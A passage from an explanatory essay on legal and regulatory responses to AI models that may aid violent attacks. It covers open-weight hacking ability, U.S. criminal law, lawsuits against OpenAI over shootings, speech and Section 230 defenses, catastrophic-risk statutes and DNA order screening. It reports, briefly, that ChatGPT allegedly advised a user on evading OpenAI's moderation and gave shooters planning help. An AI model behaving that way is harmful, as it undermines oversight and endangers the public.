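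Moonshot's stated goal was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it argued that closed models already on the market for at least three months were stronger. By its own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek also scored higher, at 85.7 percent. This is the availability argument with competitors' models as the baseline. It has the weaknesses that Williams and colleagues identified, and one specific to open weights. Unlike the makers of the stronger closed models, Moonshot can't refuse a request or ban an attacker once someone is running a copy of its model.

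Removing hacking ability from a model also makes it less useful to defenders. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A hospital checking its old software for flaws needs some of the same ability that a criminal would use to break in.

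Hacking may be particularly hard to remove from a model because much of it is ordinary programming put to another use. Knowledge about pathogens or explosives probably overlaps less with what most customers want. In a 2025 study called *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of small models' training text. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after extensive retraining on the subject, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it, so filtering would do less to stop a person who already has a manual and wants it explained.

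### Copies that nobody can recall

Moonshot had to do this work before the release because, as AsiaOne points out, it would have less control over the model afterward. Forkast adds that Kimi K3's files can run on offline machines, beyond the reach of central monitoring. Anyone who has the files can copy them, so they can spread as the text files of the 1990s did.

The largest AI models are harder to use at home than the bomb-making texts of the 1990s were. Those texts fit on a floppy disk and any home computer could display them, but Kimi K3's files take up 1.4 terabytes and the model needs expensive equipment to run. A 13-year-old is unlikely to own that equipment, but he could rent it from a cloud computing company, which could in principle check its customers, or use a smaller model that contains less knowledge but runs on a laptop. These obstacles shrink as hardware gets cheaper and small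 models improve.

Open models also limit what controls on closed models can achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." If the same gap applies to other dangerous abilities, a company that restricts one through refusals and monitoring has less than a year before people can download a model with a similar ability. That time is still useful if software companies use it to fix flaws or governments use it to tighten checks on dangerous materials.

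Governments therefore have their best chance to act before a release. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or alters malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find security flaws. Export rules usually cover sales to known buyers abroad, so how regulators treat a file that anyone in the world can download for free will matter a great deal to companies like Moonshot.

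### Can a company know what a user is planning?

A company that violates Section 842(p) can be fined up to $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. A chatbot is neither an individual nor a legal entity, so it cannot be the defendant. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company itself intended a violent federal crime or knew that the user was planning one.

Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent against an ordinary AI company, which prohibits violent uses and loses customers and reputation when an attack involving its product makes the news. They could more easily convict someone who advertised an uncensored chatbot to would-be bombers, because he would resemble Paladin Press, which conceded that it intended its manual to help criminals.

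Whether the company has the knowledge the law requires is a harder question. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is going to blow up a courthouse, asks how, and gets a correct answer. If an employee had given that answer at work, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But perhaps no employee saw the conversation. American law has generally treated a computer program as a tool of whoever runs it, and a company can own a tool that has recorded a message without knowing what the message means. The company surely knows that some of its users are planning violence, just as the publisher of a popular manual knows that some of its readers are, but the law requires knowledge about the particular person receiving the information.

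The case against the company would be stronger if a classifier had flagged the conversation and the chatbot had kept helping. A prosecutor could then argue willful blindness, under which a court may treat a defendant as knowing something if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An ordinary backlog of unread alerts probably would not be enough, because carelessness is different from deliberate avoidance. If a reviewer had read the plan, believed it and left the account open, and the chatbot had then taught the user to make the bomb, the company would be in much the same position as Christopher Arthur after Buckshot told him why he wanted the lesson.

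This discourages companies from reading their alerts carefully, because what they learn could make them guilty. Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In May 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post.

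Section 842(p) would also be of little use in the best-known recent cases, because they are shootings. The law covers explosives, weapons of mass destruction and "destructive devices". Destructive devices include some guns with very wide barrels, but not ordinary pistols, rifles or sporting shotguns. The state of Florida and the victims' families have had to rely on other laws.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

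In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was liable for the advice ChatGPT had allegedly given the Florida State University suspect. OpenAI told Bond that it was not responsible and that ChatGPT had given factual answers that "could be found anywhere online."

That reply repeats the availability argument, which is a weak defense against a charge of helping with a crime. OpenAI has a stronger defense because aiding and abetting normally requires the helper to want the crime to succeed, and no evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI did.

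Uthmeier then filed a civil suit on June 1 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September a federal judge sent that case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The order would go far beyond anything the Senate considered for manuals, because it would restrict the development of a general-purpose product. The criminal investigation into possible charges was still under way when Rohrer reported on the request.

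Uthmeier also wants a new law that would punish corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes", according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). The proposal suggests that he doubts whether existing law is enough, as Feinstein and Biden did in 1996. A legislature that adopts it will have to decide what a prosecutor must prove about the people who run the company. If a prosecutor doesn't have to prove anything about them, a company could commit a crime through a reply that no employee wanted or could have predicted. Feinstein's first draft had a similarly loose standard.

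The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University (FSU) shooting has sued OpenAI in federal court. She argues that the company should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when a specific plan might need police investigation, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

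### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI can't argue as easily that it knew nothing about Jesse Van Rootselaar, because its employees had recommended alerting the police, according to Canadian court filings cited by Bond. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized in a local newspaper because the company hadn't done so. OpenAI has said it is overhauling its procedure for referring accounts to the police.

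By September 2026 the case against OpenAI and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting had grown to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. The province itself sued in October.

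OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) dates the request to December 7, but *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier and that a less redacted version became public that day. The judge had not yet ruled.

The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Americans ordinarily have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI denies that it has a comparable duty. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge a threat,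 while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. The families can answer that reviewers had already singled out this user. A court could limit the duty to cases in which a company's own reviewers conclude that someone is dangerous. Companies would then not have to report every violent fantasy, but they would again have a reason not to look for dangerous users.

OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's behavior, accusing the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures show that the safeguards often worked, but OpenAI's summary does not include the number of harmful requests ChatGPT answered. Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT gave her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. The refusals also weaken the claim that OpenAI could not have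 seen the danger, since each one was a sign that something might be wrong.

According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of cautious answers and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If she did switch, she may just have taken her questions to the other model, which would support the view that one company's refusals accomplish little by themselves.

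On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the quoted conversations secret. She allowed lawyers to black out only references to other people and specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The order treats weapon-making guidance in a court file as an information hazard, even though a chatbot had produced it. OpenAI had also argued that the Stored Communications Act prevented disclosure. Corley found that the company had not shown that this 1986 law, which limits when companies may disclose their customers' messages, applied to ChatGPT. People who assume that federal law protects their chats as it does their email may therefore be wrong.

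### Whether AI output is protected speech

An AI company facing such lawsuits can also argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. Character.AI was the first to try this in the recent chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A mother had sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE urged the courts to take up the question early. The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule in the case.

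The best argument for constitutional protection of AI answers is that readers have the same interest in them as in books. A student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution wants to learn, just as she would from a book, and a government that could punish any answer it disliked could control what millions of people learn. Companies also make choices about what their chatbots should say, as editors do. The argument against protection is that nobody at the company chose the words of a particular answer or knew what they would be, and that a chatbot has no opinions of its own that the Constitution protects.

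Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech may matter less for bomb-making than either side suggests. If it is speech, *Rice v. Paladin* is a precedent for holding a company liable when it means to assist a crime. If it is not, a prosecutor still has to prove the state of mind that the criminal law requires. The First Amendment matters more in negligence suits, because courts have long refused to hold publishers liable for foreseeable misuse by their readers. A company whose chatbot counts as a publisher would get much of that protection. The Florida widow has told the court that free speech cannot protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

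Section 230 offers another possible defense. Under this law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else, and a provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes an answer seems to be at least partly responsible for it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they do not think it covers generative AI, but their later opinions do not bind judges, who have to follow the text. The defense is more plausible when a chatbot merely reproduces a web page that someone else wrote.

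Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so it could not block a prosecution under Section 842(p). But it overrides inconsistent state laws, and OpenAI could therefore raise it as a defense to a criminal charge in Florida. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue the developers. Courts could then ask whether a company had designed its chatbot safely without first deciding whether the company was a publisher.

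### What counts as a catastrophe

The newest AI statutes focus less on individual answers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which an AI model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

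Conventional bombs are not on that list. If a chatbot helped someone repeat the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, the death toll would be more than three times the threshold, but the attack would not meet the definition as long as a human was directing it. The main state law on dangerous AI therefore largely leaves out bomb-making instructions, which occupied the Senate for four years.

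SB 53 also excludes information from a model if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This writes the availability argument into law, with two useful limits. A company cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's, so the baseline doesn't rise with every release. The words "substantially similar form" also leave room to argue that a clear plan tailored to one user differs from the same facts scattered across twenty technical papers. However, the exception has no test for how hard the public source is to find, so an obscure document might still count.

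New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the definition close to California's, including its exception for public information.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to obligations in the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign it must meet those obligations in another way. The code's safety chapter asks makers of the most capable models to assess whether a model enables attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The chapter has no separate exception for public information. A company can still argue that facts anyone can find don't lower a barrier, but it has to consider whether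 the model makes those facts easier to use, which is closer to measuring uplift.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same as California | No fixed number of victims |
| Conventional bombs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
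| Exception for public information | Yes | Yes | No separate exception |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The code also lists safeguards a company might use, such as filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse. The safeguards must suit how the company distributes the model. This is hard to achieve with open weights, because the company can't monitor models running on other people's machines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than some companies earn in an hour.

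None of the three makes a company pay the victims when its chatbot helps an attacker. They are mainly meant to make companies look for dangers, publish plans for handling them, and tell officials when something goes wrong. The Senate had no comparable option in the 1990s because the publisher of a text file had no tests to run and often had no known address.

### Checking orders for DNA

Rules on materials don't depend on where an attacker got his instructions. Europe's rules on explosives precursors are one example. For biological weapons, the closest equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy online from companies that make it to specification. A careful seller compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist checks who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose.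 Most customers notice nothing, though a researcher working on a dangerous pathogen may wait longer and have to supply documents.

Many large sellers have screened voluntarily since 2009 through an industry consortium, but this leaves gaps. In a test approved by the FBI in 2023, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Like a chatbot compliance test, this demonstrated access, not the ability to make a virus from the fragments. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could also redesign known toxins so that screening software missed them. Improved versions of the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

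American rules have lagged behind. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The original framework relied on conditions attached to federal grants, so it would not have covered buyers who used their own money. A Senate bill from early 2026, sponsored by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department require sellers in general to screen orders. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a biotechnology law.
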